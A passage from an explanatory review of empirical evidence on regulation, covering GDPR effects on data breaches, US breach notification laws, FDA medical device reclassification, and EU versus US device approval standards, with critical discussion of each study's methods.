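The benefit to individuals is therefore unclear. A person gains if no criminal has their data, but gains little if the data come from one large breach instead of several small ones. Frailey could not count how many different people appeared in the packages, so the study cannot show whether the average European's risk fell. In Frailey's model, buyers of stolen data could even be better off, because fewer of the packages on sale would be nearly worthless.

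### Breaches at American firms

*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compared breaches at 1,013 American companies, some of which had to comply with the GDPR and some of which did not. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, put the difference at 10 fewer breaches a year for the regulated firms, mostly because of less hacking and malware. That kept up to 34 million records a year from leaking and saved the firms between $205 million and $561 million a year in the cost of dealing with breaches. The regulated firms also increased their investment relative to the others.

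Investors expected the law to cost far more than that. In the week enforcement began, the regulated firms lost 0.6 to 1.1 percent of their market value relative to the control group, or $42 billion to $76 billion (the journal abstract gives the lower bound as 0.7 percent). Their sales then grew about 6 percentage points more slowly than the control group's. Even if the yearly savings continued forever, they would be worth only $4 billion to $11 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. This comparison leaves out any benefit to the people whose data stayed private, which was the purpose of the law.

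The study's main weakness is its control group of health care, banking and insurance firms, which Motoki and Pinto chose because stricter data laws already covered them. Hackers have reasons unrelated to the GDPR to attack hospitals and banks. If attacks on those industries grew faster after 2018, the other firms would seem to have improved even if the GDPR had done nothing. The stock market result has a similar problem, because anything else that favoured banks, insurers and health care firms that week would look like an effect of the law. Investors had also known about the GDPR for two years, so some of the loss may have come earlier.

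Motoki and Pinto also measured whether firms reported a breach, not whether one happened. A firm that fears a fine has a reason to prevent breaches but also to leave them unreported. Still, Frailey found fewer breaches using data from criminals instead of firms, so a real reduction is more likely given both studies than given either alone.

### Why notifications rose

Firms reported more data breaches to European regulators in 2025, after several years in which the number was roughly level. Bloomberg Law's *Companies’ Reporting of Cyber Incidents in EU Jumped in 2025* (2026) cites a yearly survey by the law firm DLA Piper, in which the daily average rose by 22 percent and passed 400 for the first time since 2018.

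These figures count notifications, and the GDPR itself created the general duty to notify regulators, so there is no comparable count from before the law. Notifications can rise because firms report a larger share of their breaches. If 1,000 breaches happen every day and the share firms report rises from 33 to 40 percent, notifications rise by about a fifth. DLA Piper attributes the 2025 increase partly to more attacks and partly to a wave of new laws with their own disclosure duties. The count does not measure how much each contributed, or how many breaches Europe would have had without the GDPR, since attacks may have become more common everywhere.

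### Laws that require only disclosure

The United States offers a test of disclosure rules without a general duty to secure data. Between 2003 and 2018 every state passed a law that makes firms tell people when a breach has exposed their data. Lawmakers expected customers to leave careless firms, which would give all firms a reason to invest in security.

US states adopted breach notification laws in different years, so researchers can compare early adopters with late ones, which they cannot do with the GDPR. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, made this comparison for 2005 to 2019. They found no change in the number of breaches or in the number of records lost, for any kind of breach or version of the law they examined. Identity theft fell in the years up to 2010, but they found no effect on it over the whole period.

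They describe these results as precise nulls. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out a large effect, whereas Frailey's margin for stolen records is too wide to rule out much. But the laws could still have a benefit that these results miss, for two reasons. The laws usually apply according to where the customer lives, so a national retailer had to comply with California's law from 2003 even if its own state had none, and firms in the control states were therefore partly regulated. The laws also expose breaches that firms would once have hidden, so the recorded number could stay level even if the true number fell.

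There is also evidence that customers put less pressure on firms than expected. Hydari, Liang and Telang (*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, 2024) studied a large breach at an American retailer and found no sign that its revenue fell. Fines may worry firms more. Motoki and Pinto found that when firms announced breaches after 2018, those under the GDPR lost up to 5.3 percent more of their share price over five days than the others, although the study covered only 62 breaches.

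The GDPR requires disclosure too, but it adds security requirements, limits how much data firms keep and backs these duties with large fines. If American disclosure laws achieved little, the GDPR's other duties are the more likely cause of the fall in breaches that Frailey measured. This is only indirect evidence, since no study has separated the effects of the GDPR's different duties.

### The French regulator's estimate

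CNIL, the French data protection regulator, has nevertheless based its estimate of the GDPR's benefits only on the duty to notify victims of data breaches. Its *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) estimates that this duty prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. Companies received 82 percent of the benefit, because they reimburse most victims and lose sales when victims stop shopping online.

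CNIL estimated what identity theft costs Europeans from a survey of 6,394 people in six countries, then assumed that notification had reduced the number of cases by a percentage taken from earlier research. It did not measure identity theft before and after the GDPR. The lower figure uses a 2.5 percent reduction, from a 2020 study by Bisogni and Asghari, and the higher one uses 6.1 percent, from a 2011 study of American notification laws by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti. The estimated benefit would be zero if notification had not reduced identity theft. Vaaler and Greenwood also found an early fall in identity theft, but it disappeared when they extended the data to 2019. CNIL wrote that economists had studied the effect twice, and did not mention this result.

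About a third of the total also depends on a guess about how long victims stay wary of shopping online. The evidence comes from a study of a German credit card provider's transaction data, which followed victims for only 18 weeks after a theft. CNIL assumed that the effect fades by 0.5 or 1 percent a week and acknowledged that it had found no research on the rate.

CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and so has an interest in showing that the law works. It was open about its method, called the figure preliminary and noted that it left out the security duties, which may have done more good than notification. But its evidence on those duties is thin. The share of French companies that had updated their security procedures in the past year rose from 14.2 percent in 2015 to 18.3 percent in 2019, which CNIL credits to the GDPR. By 2022 the share had fallen to 12.1 percent, lower than before the law.

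## US medical devices moved to a lighter class

The GDPR took effect across Europe on a single day, which left researchers without a good control group. American medical device law allows a better comparison because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes relaxes its rules for one type of device and leaves similar types alone. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers compared the two groups using four decades of records. Rogers found that lighter rules brought more new products and new firms, and concluded that they did not make devices more dangerous. The evidence is much stronger on new products than on safety.

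### What each class demands

American law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. The FDA has assigned about 1,700 generic device types to these classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Firms must follow general controls for devices in every class. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists registration, good manufacturing practice, and reports of injuries and recalls among these controls.

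Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, face only these controls. Class II devices also face special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries and labelling rules. The firm must usually also notify the FDA, showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the law, seldom requires a clinical trial. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the firm generally has to present clinical evidence about the device itself.

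| Class | Usual step before sale | Average FDA-related cost to the firm | Share of device codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Registration | Not estimated | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | 510(k) notification | $24 million | 56% |
| III (high risk) | Premarket approval | $75 million | 2% |

The cost estimates come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms, which reported their own spending and had reason to want lighter rules. FDA fees are a small part of this spending. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* sets the fee for the year to September 2027 at $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for premarket approval. The clinical study is the biggest cost for Class III devices. A 510(k) delays a product by ten months on average.

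A device's class does not always reflect its risk. According to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, a device type new since 1976 starts in Class III regardless of risk, although a firm can now ask for a lower class at the outset. Some older Class III types went through the lighter 510(k) route while the FDA decided how to regulate them.

### How a type moves down

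The FDA can reclassify a type of device on its own initiative or after a petition from a manufacturer. The FDA's *Reclassification* describes the usual procedure since 2012. Officials publish a proposed order with the scientific evidence, hold a meeting of an expert panel and consider public comments. To move a type from Class III to II, they need evidence that general and special controls together provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. To move it to Class I, they need evidence that general controls alone are enough. Between 2013 and 2025 the FDA moved 33 types to a lighter class and 10 to a stricter one. The 10 included surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse and staplers for internal use.

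Reclassification can be very slow. In 1994 the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses, but not extended-wear ones, from Class III to Class II, about ten years after it had privately concluded that the daily-wear lenses were safe enough. The delay arose because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. This delay helps researchers because it means the change did not coincide with a technical breakthrough that would have produced new lenses anyway.

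Rogers's moves from Class II to I came mainly in two waves, in 1996 and 1998. For the first, the FDA scored device types with an internal formula, which Rogers approximates from injury reports:

score = 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries

Types with low scores no longer needed a 510(k). The FDA's own formula also accounted for a device's use and benefits, and the agency did not publish the cutoff. In 1998 Congress had the FDA list Class II devices that no longer needed a 510(k), and the agency chose types with no recent reported deaths and well-understood behaviour. Rogers calls both waves moves to Class I, but some of these devices may formally have stayed in Class II with an exemption. Either way, they no longer needed premarket review but were still subject to the general controls. The study therefore tests premarket review, and provides little evidence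 about what would happen if firms no longer had to follow manufacturing rules or report injuries.

### How Rogers made the comparison

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to II on its own initiative, including contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. The main analysis leaves out device types that moved after a petition, because firms tend to petition when they already have a product in mind. Patents for the petitioned types jumped in the year of the announcement. The group that moved from Class II to I has about 120 device types, 56 of them released after 1996.

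Rogers used three kinds of control group:

- Matched controls are types that the FDA never reclassified and that had similar numbers of patents, new firms or injuries in the preceding five years. Rogers prefers this group.
- Intuitive controls treat similar conditions. For daily-wear contact lenses, the control is extended-wear lenses.
- Later-treated controls are types that the FDA reclassified only after the period studied, which suggests that they were also near the borderline.

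Rogers used a "stacked" difference-in-differences design, which compares each reclassified device type only with types whose rules did not change, then pools the results. The FDA reclassified types in different years, so an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation might have used contact lenses, relaxed in 1994, as a control for spinal implants, relaxed in 2007, while the lens market was still adjusting to its own change. In the decade before reclassification, the reclassified types and their controls followed similar trends in innovation.

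The table gives the main results against matched controls. All figures are per device type per year.

| Outcome | Before | Estimated change | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | |
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | Yes |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | Yes |
| Firms submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42 | Yes |
| Established firms entering the type | 0.28 | +1.38 | Yes |
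| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | Yes |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | No |
| **Class II to I** | | | |
| Patents | 16.46 | +10.35 | No |
| Firms patenting in the type for the first time | 7.45 | +5.38 | Yes |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 | Yes |
| Reported deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | No |

### More products, from a low base

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by 141 percent and new devices by 316 percent relative to matched controls. Comparisons with the other control groups gave larger increases, about 300 percent for patents and up to 337 percent for new devices. Later patents also received more citations, a common sign of quality. In a model that compares percentage changes instead of absolute ones, Rogers still found that patents rose by 82 to 156 percent. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

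The timing suggests two effects. Device submissions jumped at once, probably because firms had products waiting, some of which they already sold in Europe under laxer rules. Patents rose gradually over several years, as they would if firms had started new research. Rogers's keyword search for patents also turned up related drugs and other technologies. When only the patents that a language model identified as devices are counted, the absolute increase is about a third smaller but still 155 percent of the starting level.

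The largest percentage increases started from very small numbers. Entry by first-time firms rose by 600 percent, from 0.07 to 0.49 firms per device type per year, or from about one firm a year to six across all twelve types. Established firms accounted for more than three times as many of the additional entries as first-time firms did. Rogers describes the expansion by established firms as smaller than the inflow of newcomers, which is true only in percentage terms (a fivefold increase).

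After devices moved to a lighter class, firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent. This comparison calls for caution because the inexperienced firms started from lower rates. Still, the finding that they benefited most is consistent with the GDPR burdening small firms most.

The results for devices moved from Class II to Class I are smaller and less certain. Patents rose by about 63 percent against matched controls, but the margin of error includes zero. In the percentage model, the estimates run from a 10 percent fall to a 20 percent rise, and none differs reliably from zero. New firms rose by 72 percent, but that rise also disappears in the percentage model. Rogers could not use device submissions as a check because most Class I devices never go through FDA review.

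Patients and insurers may still have gained from lower prices. After the move to Class I, the average payment for outpatient procedures that use the devices fell by about 27 percent (0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which Rogers reports as 32 percent). This estimate is based on 15 device types, mostly laboratory tests and simple equipment such as hospital beds. When human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures, the fall was about 13 percent. Prices did not change after moves from Class III to II. In a 2023 article for ProMarket, however, Rogers had reported a fall of roughly 35 percent for those moves and a 1,000 percent rise in new manufacturers, so the exact figures are best treated as provisional.

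### More hospitalisations after the first move

Rogers measured harm with MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, which holds about 9.7 million reports that a device may have caused or contributed to an injury or malfunction. Manufacturers must report serious events. One typical report describes a spinal implant that broke inside a patient and had to be removed in a second operation. Nobody verifies the reports, many events go unreported, and the database does not record how often people use each device. The FDA warns against treating the counts as a measure of safety.

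Reported hospitalisations probably rose after device types moved from Class III to Class II, although Rogers reports no consistent change in serious events and the paper's abstract states that severe adverse events do not increase. Rogers's preferred estimate is about three more hospitalisations per device type per year, from a starting level of one every four years. Estimates using the other two control groups are almost the same, with a wider margin of error. Rogers also reran the comparison using three other statistical methods, each with all three control groups. All nine estimates show a rise, and six are significant at the 5 percent level.

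This does not prove that lighter review made these moderate-risk devices less safe. About four times as many new devices reached the FDA each year, so doctors probably used these types more. Rogers could not calculate injuries per use, because only three of the twelve types had links to insurance claims.

### Fewer hospitalisations after the second move

Rogers estimates that moving device types from Class II to Class I reduced hospitalisations by 61 to 71 percent and deaths by perhaps 40 to 70 percent. Firms also became about twice as likely to file a patent that mentioned safety. For the 15 device types that Rogers could link to insurance claims, the fall in serious events was just as clear when measured per procedure.

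Reports of hospitalisations rose in both groups, but rose less for the devices that had left review. The fall of 1.77 in the table is the difference between these two increases, which is why it can exceed the starting level of 0.14. If 1.77 is about 65 percent of the counterfactual, the controls' experience implies about 2.7 hospitalisations per type per year, while the released types had about 1, roughly seven times as many as before.

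In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, slides for a US Federal Trade Commission conference, Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, identified a likely reason why they rose. The database added new kinds of reports over time. Reports from hospitals and other users began to appear in 1991, those from distributors and voluntary reporters in 1993, and those from manufacturers in 1996, the year of the first large wave of releases. The years before the change may therefore be a poor guide to the years after it. The similar earlier trends are also weak evidence, because the database recorded so few events that almost any two device types would have looked alike.

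Suppose the database captures one injury in ten before 1996 and every injury afterwards. A released device truly injures 1 person a year, and a control device injures 3. The recorded figures go from 0.1 to 1 for the released device and from 0.3 to 3 for the control:

(1 − 0.1) − (3 − 0.3) = 0.9 − 2.7 = −1.8

This is almost exactly Rogers's estimate, although neither device became any safer.

Rogers has a partial answer. In the example, reports rose tenfold for both devices, so a model that compares percentage changes would correctly show no effect. Rogers uses such a model and finds that hospitalisations fell by about 70 to 80 percent. An equal percentage increase in reporting for all devices therefore cannot explain the result, but it could be explained if manufacturers' reports raised the totals for the control devices by a larger percentage.

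Fiedler had suggested using only the kinds of report that the database collected throughout, and the 2025 version of the study does something close to that. It finds that serious events reported by anyone other than a manufacturer also fell, even though those reports were not affected by the 1996 break. This is the best evidence that the improvement was real, but it does not explain why the FDA released some types and kept others that looked the same in the data. Officials chose types with well-understood risks, so the devices they kept under review may have been more dangerous in ways that appeared in the database only once more people were reporting.

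Rogers also found about half as many recalls among the released device types as among controls. But the recall data begin in 2000, after both waves, and the gap did not appear until about seven years after release. Recalls also depend heavily on adverse event reports, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, so they are not an independent check.

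### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to the fear of lawsuits, which replaced the FDA's review. In the early 1990s courts often held that FDA clearance of a Class II device blocked injury claims under state law. A firm selling a Class I device had no such defence. Once a type of device no longer needed FDA review, its makers had to pay for the injuries they caused, so they had more reason to prevent them.

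The theory predicts that large firms will respond more than small ones. A firm with $5 million in assets that faces a $50 million judgment can lose only $5 million, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest. A firm with $500 million would have to pay in full. Among publicly listed companies, the largest third became over 150 percent more likely to file a safety-related patent, and serious events fell less at small firms. These results fit the theory, although larger firms may simply have had more money for safety research.

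Rogers's other test uses the FDA's 2015 decision to drop the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 types of Class II device. Most of these devices already had little protection from lawsuits, so the change removed review without adding liability. Hospitalisations, deaths and recalls did not change measurably, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers concludes that liability caused the earlier improvement. But the 2015 result fits Fiedler's objection equally well. If the earlier gain came from new reporting rules, it should not appear in the 2015 test, because the database's coverage was no longer changing in the same way.

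The legal history is another difficulty for the liability explanation. Courts gave Class II devices less protection from liability after the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. In earlier slides, Rogers wrote that nearly every court had protected Class II and Class III devices before then, and that only Class III kept its protection afterwards. The decision came before the 1998 wave and applied to Class II devices whether or not they left review. Types that the FDA did not release until 2019 therefore lost their protection at the same time as types released in 1998, so leaving review should have made little difference to liability between the two groups. Yet the estimated fall in hospitalisations is largest, though least precise, when measured against the types released later. Courts may have taken years to apply the decision, but the liability explanation needs a comparison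 of the 1996 and 1998 waves to be convincing.

There is better evidence for the general claim that device makers respond to lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that premarket approval blocks many injury claims. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones, as expected if fear of lawsuits had been holding firms back. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* summarises research that found firms introduce fewer new products in device categories that attract lawsuits.

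Liability can replace review only if patients can sue. In *Medical Device Dangers*, the legal scholar George Horvath argues that lawsuits push manufacturers to find out how risky their devices are, and that courts are making these suits harder to bring. Rogers proposes requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their safety.

### The age of the technology

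Rogers's other explanation is that review matters less once people understand how a device fails. Engineers and regulators learn from early failures and write the lessons into standards, so reviewing every new product should then reveal few new problems. To test this, Rogers estimated the effect of reclassification separately for each device type and compared it with the type's age, counted from the first clinical study, patent or FDA submission.

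The measure of harm here is the share of reports that describe a serious event. After a move from Class III to II, this share tended to rise for young device types and fall for old ones, with an estimated change of zero at about 30 years. For moves from Class II to I, the estimated change is zero at about 63 years. Rogers suggests that regulators could use these ages as a guide, and notes that over 80 percent of current Class III types and a quarter of Class II types are already past them.

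These thresholds are far too uncertain to use as rules. The Class III threshold rests on 25 device types, and the calculation also adjusts for several other characteristics of those types. The Class II threshold uses 293 types, but the estimated benefit of age is tiny, about 0.3 percentage points per decade, and falls within the margin of error when Rogers uses counts of serious events instead of the share of reports that are serious. That share is also an awkward measure, because it can fall when minor complaints increase. If 10 of 100 reports are serious one year and 10 of 200 the next, the share halves although just as many people were seriously harmed.

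The idea is plausible, and it implies a trade-off. Rogers found that moving a device type from Class III to Class II increased patents most when the type was young, so lighter rules would bring the most innovation in the devices whose dangers people understand least.

### What the gains are worth

Rogers estimates that releasing a type from Class II is worth about $53 million a year. Almost all of this comes from nine additional patents a year. Each is worth $27 million to the firm's shareholders, and Rogers counts one-fifth of that as a gain to society and the rest as business taken from rivals:

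9 × $27 million × 0.2 = $48.6 million

The other $4.3 million comes from fewer deaths. For a move from Class III to II, the same method gives $32 million in benefits, but Rogers subtracts $10.8 million for about one additional death per device type per year. The estimate of additional deaths is uncertain, and its range includes zero.

Fiedler doubted that one-fifth was the right share and noted that the calculation left out the cost of the research behind the new patents. The calculation also omits the value to patients of better devices, which could make the benefit larger. The total depends heavily on such choices. In a 2023 research brief, Rogers estimated the possible gain from releasing all current Class II types at up to $55 billion a year, while the figure in the conference slides was $132 billion.

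Those totals also depend on the assumption that the remaining device types would respond like those the FDA moved down. Fiedler thought this unlikely for Class III, because the types that moved down differed greatly from those that stayed. Rogers likewise says the estimates apply to lower-risk types within each class.

Every device type in the study's main analysis existed before 1997, and each of the twelve Class III types had already been through at least one premarket approval application. The results therefore cannot show what would happen if firms could sell a wholly new kind of device without review. They also do not show that the original review was unnecessary, since the evidence that let the FDA relax its rules for contact lenses came largely from applications those rules had required.

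## Approving medical devices in Europe and the United States

Within one country, all wholly new high-risk devices face the same review, which makes the review's effects hard to study. But Europe and the United States long required very different amounts of clinical evidence for the same products, and researchers have used that difference to estimate the value of the extra evidence required in the United States.

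### Two standards of proof

Under an EU directive of 1993, a firm needed a CE mark to sell a high-risk device, and a mark obtained in one member state was valid in all. Private organisations called notified bodies awarded it. National authorities licensed and audited more than 70 of these bodies, but the manufacturer could choose any that covered its type of device. The firm had to show that the device was safe and performed as intended, for which a fairly small trial was usually enough. The FDA also requires proof that a Class III device is effective. This generally means randomised trials, which can involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars.

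Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, trace this difference to political history. Congress passed the American law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured several thousand women. European officials wrote theirs after a long and frustrating attempt to harmonise national rules on food and drugs, and they wanted to avoid another slow government approval process. Rates of heart disease and of the relevant procedures are similar in the two regions, so differences in which devices reached the market probably reflect the rules rather than the patients.

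The European system was also secretive. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an email in which a notified body said that it worked on the manufacturer's behalf and regarded the clinical data as commercially sensitive. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) had to use Austrian assessments of whether insurers should pay for treatments in place of the evidence that notified bodies had seen. They examined 27 devices for ten heart and blood-vessel treatments. Europe had approved these treatments three to seven years before the United States, and only seven of the devices also had FDA approval.

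Early access helped some patients and hurt others. The American Heart Association's *Federal Regulations as Accelerators* describes the argument that many Americans could have benefited from life-saving heart valves fitted through a catheter when most of Europe already had them. It also lists promising heart devices that proved useless, such as catheters for treating the kidney's nerves, or harmful, such as stents designed to dissolve.

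### What European doctors learned from American trials

Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used monthly prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK.

| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market at one time (average) | 39 | 11 |
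| Stents on the market at any point | 109 | 21 |
| Stents with a published trial before entry | 20% | 86% |
| Patients in those trials (median) | 280 | 1,313 |
| Total length of those trials (median) | 19 months | 28 months |

American trials took longer mainly because they recruited more patients. Stents that reached the United States arrived ten months after their European launch on average, and the more advanced drug-releasing stents arrived 17 months after. In a typical month, about half of the stents that European doctors implanted were not yet available to Americans.

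Grennan and Town tested whether the extra trials were useful by comparing stents on sale in Europe that were going through American trials at the time with those that were not. If doctors learned from the trials, they should have changed how they used the first group but not the second. Over two years, average use of the stents in trials, relative to patients who had a diagnostic scan but received no stent, rose about 2.7-fold. Differences in use between these stents also narrowed by more than half, as they would if doctors were settling on a view of each one's quality.

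Use of the other stents rose about 1.6-fold in Grennan and Town's figures, although they describe it as flat, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant for either measure. The case for learning is therefore weaker than they imply, but other evidence supports it. Angioplasty balloons, which face similar rules in both regions, showed no sign of the same pattern. European sales of CoStar, a promising stent, collapsed when a large American trial found it less effective than existing ones.

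### How long a trial should last

A longer trial gives doctors better information, but it delays the product and costs the manufacturer more. Grennan and Town built a model to find the best balance, which works as follows:

1. A firm invents a stent whose true quality nobody knows, including the firm.
2. The tests that Europe requires give everyone a rough estimate of its quality.
3. Each further month of trials improves the estimate, but also delays the launch by a month and costs the firm $1.6 million.
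4. Doctors choose the stent with the highest expected quality, after a deduction for uncertainty and a small one for price.
5. The regulator sets the length of the trial, and firms decide whether the product is still worth launching.

Grennan and Town estimated the values in the model from hospital purchases. The remaining uncertainty after T extra months of trials, measured as a standard deviation on the model's scale of quality, is approximately:

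uncertainty = 1 ÷ √(10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T)

Without any tests, uncertainty about a stent's quality would be 0.31. The European tests reduce it to 0.19. A further year of trials would reduce it to 0.14, and a second year only to 0.12. The European tests are as informative as almost 12 months of American trials. Without any testing, the share of scanned patients who receive a stent would fall by about half.

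Requiring trials to run 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did would have maximized the combined benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. The gain would have been 4 percent if many firms dropped out because trials are expensive, and 6 percent if none did. With 12 extra months, 76 new stents would have entered over the decade if no firms dropped out, and 32 if many did. The benefit changes much less than the number of products because the first stents to disappear are mostly the worst ones. Janßen and colleagues found the opposite for apps. A likely reason for the difference is that early tests give stent makers a fair idea of which products are good.

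American policy was close to this optimum. European policy was too lax, but Europe lost less from this because its doctors could read the results of American trials. Accounting for this reduces the estimated gain from stricter European rules to between 1 and 3 percent, and the lower figure is not distinguishable from zero. If the United States had cut its requirements to the European level, Europeans would have lost 6.4 percent of the benefit they got from stents.

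The result depends on the type of product. There would have been almost no reason to require more testing than Europe did if new stents had varied half as much in quality, or if trials had cost five times as much and firms had dropped out in response. Grennan and Town advise caution in applying the estimate to other products.

They also found that doctors learned almost nothing from using stents outside trials, because nobody systematically linked patients' outcomes to the stents they received. If monitoring after approval were as informative as a trial, at no extra cost, Europe would need no additional trials before approval and the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent. That is an upper limit, since ordinary use has no randomised control group.

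Both regions in the study required safety tests, so only its simulation of a market without tests can indicate what they were worth. The model also takes the inventions as given, so it would miss the effect if a stricter rule discouraged firms from developing new stents. Rogers measured this kind of effect through patents.

### Safety alerts after approval

The main evidence on safety comes from *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, a 2016 paper by Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, then searched official databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

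Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27 percent) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent). After adjusting for device type, company size, approval route and time, Hwang and colleagues found that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. The margin of error is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, because the American group had so few events. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

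Weaker evidence may not fully explain why devices approved first in Europe have more safety alerts, because the group is mixed. It includes 103 devices that the FDA had not approved. An American review might have stopped some of these, but firms may have kept others out of the United States for commercial reasons. Among the devices approved in both regions, 40 percent went through the FDA's lighter 510(k) route. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that the median gap between European and American approval was one month for these devices, compared with 36 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval. A device that reached Europe a month early had probably not been through much less testing, so for many devices the order of approval is a poor measure of the evidence behind them.

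Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. They do not show how many patients were injured, and like adverse event reports, they can increase even when devices are no more dangerous. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a British study by Heneghan and colleagues in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. The rise probably came from manufacturers becoming much more willing to send notices. Heneghan and colleagues asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the clinical evidence behind the approval, and only four manufacturers supplied them.

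The earlier evidence was even weaker. Boston Consulting Group reported no difference in recalls among devices sold in both regions, but that comparison leaves out devices the FDA never approved. The FDA responded with 12 devices that had been approved in Europe but not in the United States. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's test of effectiveness. The FDA chose those cases to make its point, so they do not show how often such failures happened. Hwang and colleagues' study is better than either, and devices approved first in Europe probably had more safety problems, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

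The study's other finding, on unpublished trials, is less open to dispute. Hwang and colleagues found published results from the main trial for only 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations. European doctors often chose among new devices with little public evidence about any of them.

### Recalls and the American routes

The American system also has weaknesses. An Institute of Medicine report called for an end to the 510(k) route because the route could not assure safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval is stricter, but *From Registry to Reality* notes that it requires only a minority of manufacturers to run randomised, blinded trials, and that the evidence often consists of indirect measures of patients' health.

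Recall rates are hard to compare between the two routes because the FDA sends the most dangerous devices through premarket approval, so a difference in rates mixes the effect of the review with the danger of the device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017 until the end of 2019, and adjusted for the medical specialty that uses them. The adjustment helps only partly, because heart surgeons, for example, use both simple instruments and implants that keep people alive. Recalls also differ in seriousness, which the FDA grades in three classes, and a single fault can lead to recalls of several parts of one device. The study counted recalls issued on the same day as one.

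### The cost of going first

Strict review can also affect which firms innovate. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first firm to win approval for a new kind of high-risk device in the United States spent 34 percent longer in review than the firms that followed. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. A rough calculation put the cost of the delay at 7 percent or more of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of medicines had instead found an advantage for firms that went first.

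Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the difficulty of assessing new technology probably doesn't explain why pioneers are slower. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation* describes Stern's distinction between uncertainty about the technology and uncertainty about what an application should contain. Uncertainty about the application seems to cause much of the delay, and a regulator can reduce it without lowering its standards.

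This complicates the usual case for flexible rules. When officials decide case by case what evidence they want, the first applicant has to find out by trial and error, and its competitors benefit from what it learns. A written guideline is more rigid, but it helps later applicants. It cannot help the first firm unless officials write it in advance, when they know least about the technology.

Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which Stern considers consistent with delay costing more for firms that are short of money. This pattern also fits Rogers's finding that inexperienced firms gained most from lighter review. However, small firms may avoid new markets for other reasons, such as the cost of training doctors to use an unfamiliar product.

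### Europe's stricter regulation

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and applied it from 2021. This regulation and a parallel one for diagnostic tests replaced the EU's earlier directives. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) describes the main changes. Manufacturers must supply stronger clinical evidence and keep collecting it after launch. The regulation covers more products, including more software, and moves many products that were already covered to a higher risk class. Each device gets a unique identifier, and a public database called EUDAMED records devices and their certificates.

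Devices already on the market needed new certificates too, and fewer notified bodies were left to issue them. The resulting queues led the EU to extend the transition periods several times, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. Firms that applied in time now have until the end of 2027 to recertify their older Class III devices and riskier implants, and until the end of 2028 for most others.

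The best-known figures on delay come from a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Manufacturers reported that certification took 19 to 22 months on average for devices and 17 to 19 months for diagnostic tests. They spent much of that time waiting for the review to start and then for the certificate. A typical large firm waited about six months before the review of its technical documents began, then 14 months for the review and another four for the certificate. These add up to 24 months, more than the survey's own total, and the survey includes no explanation for the difference.

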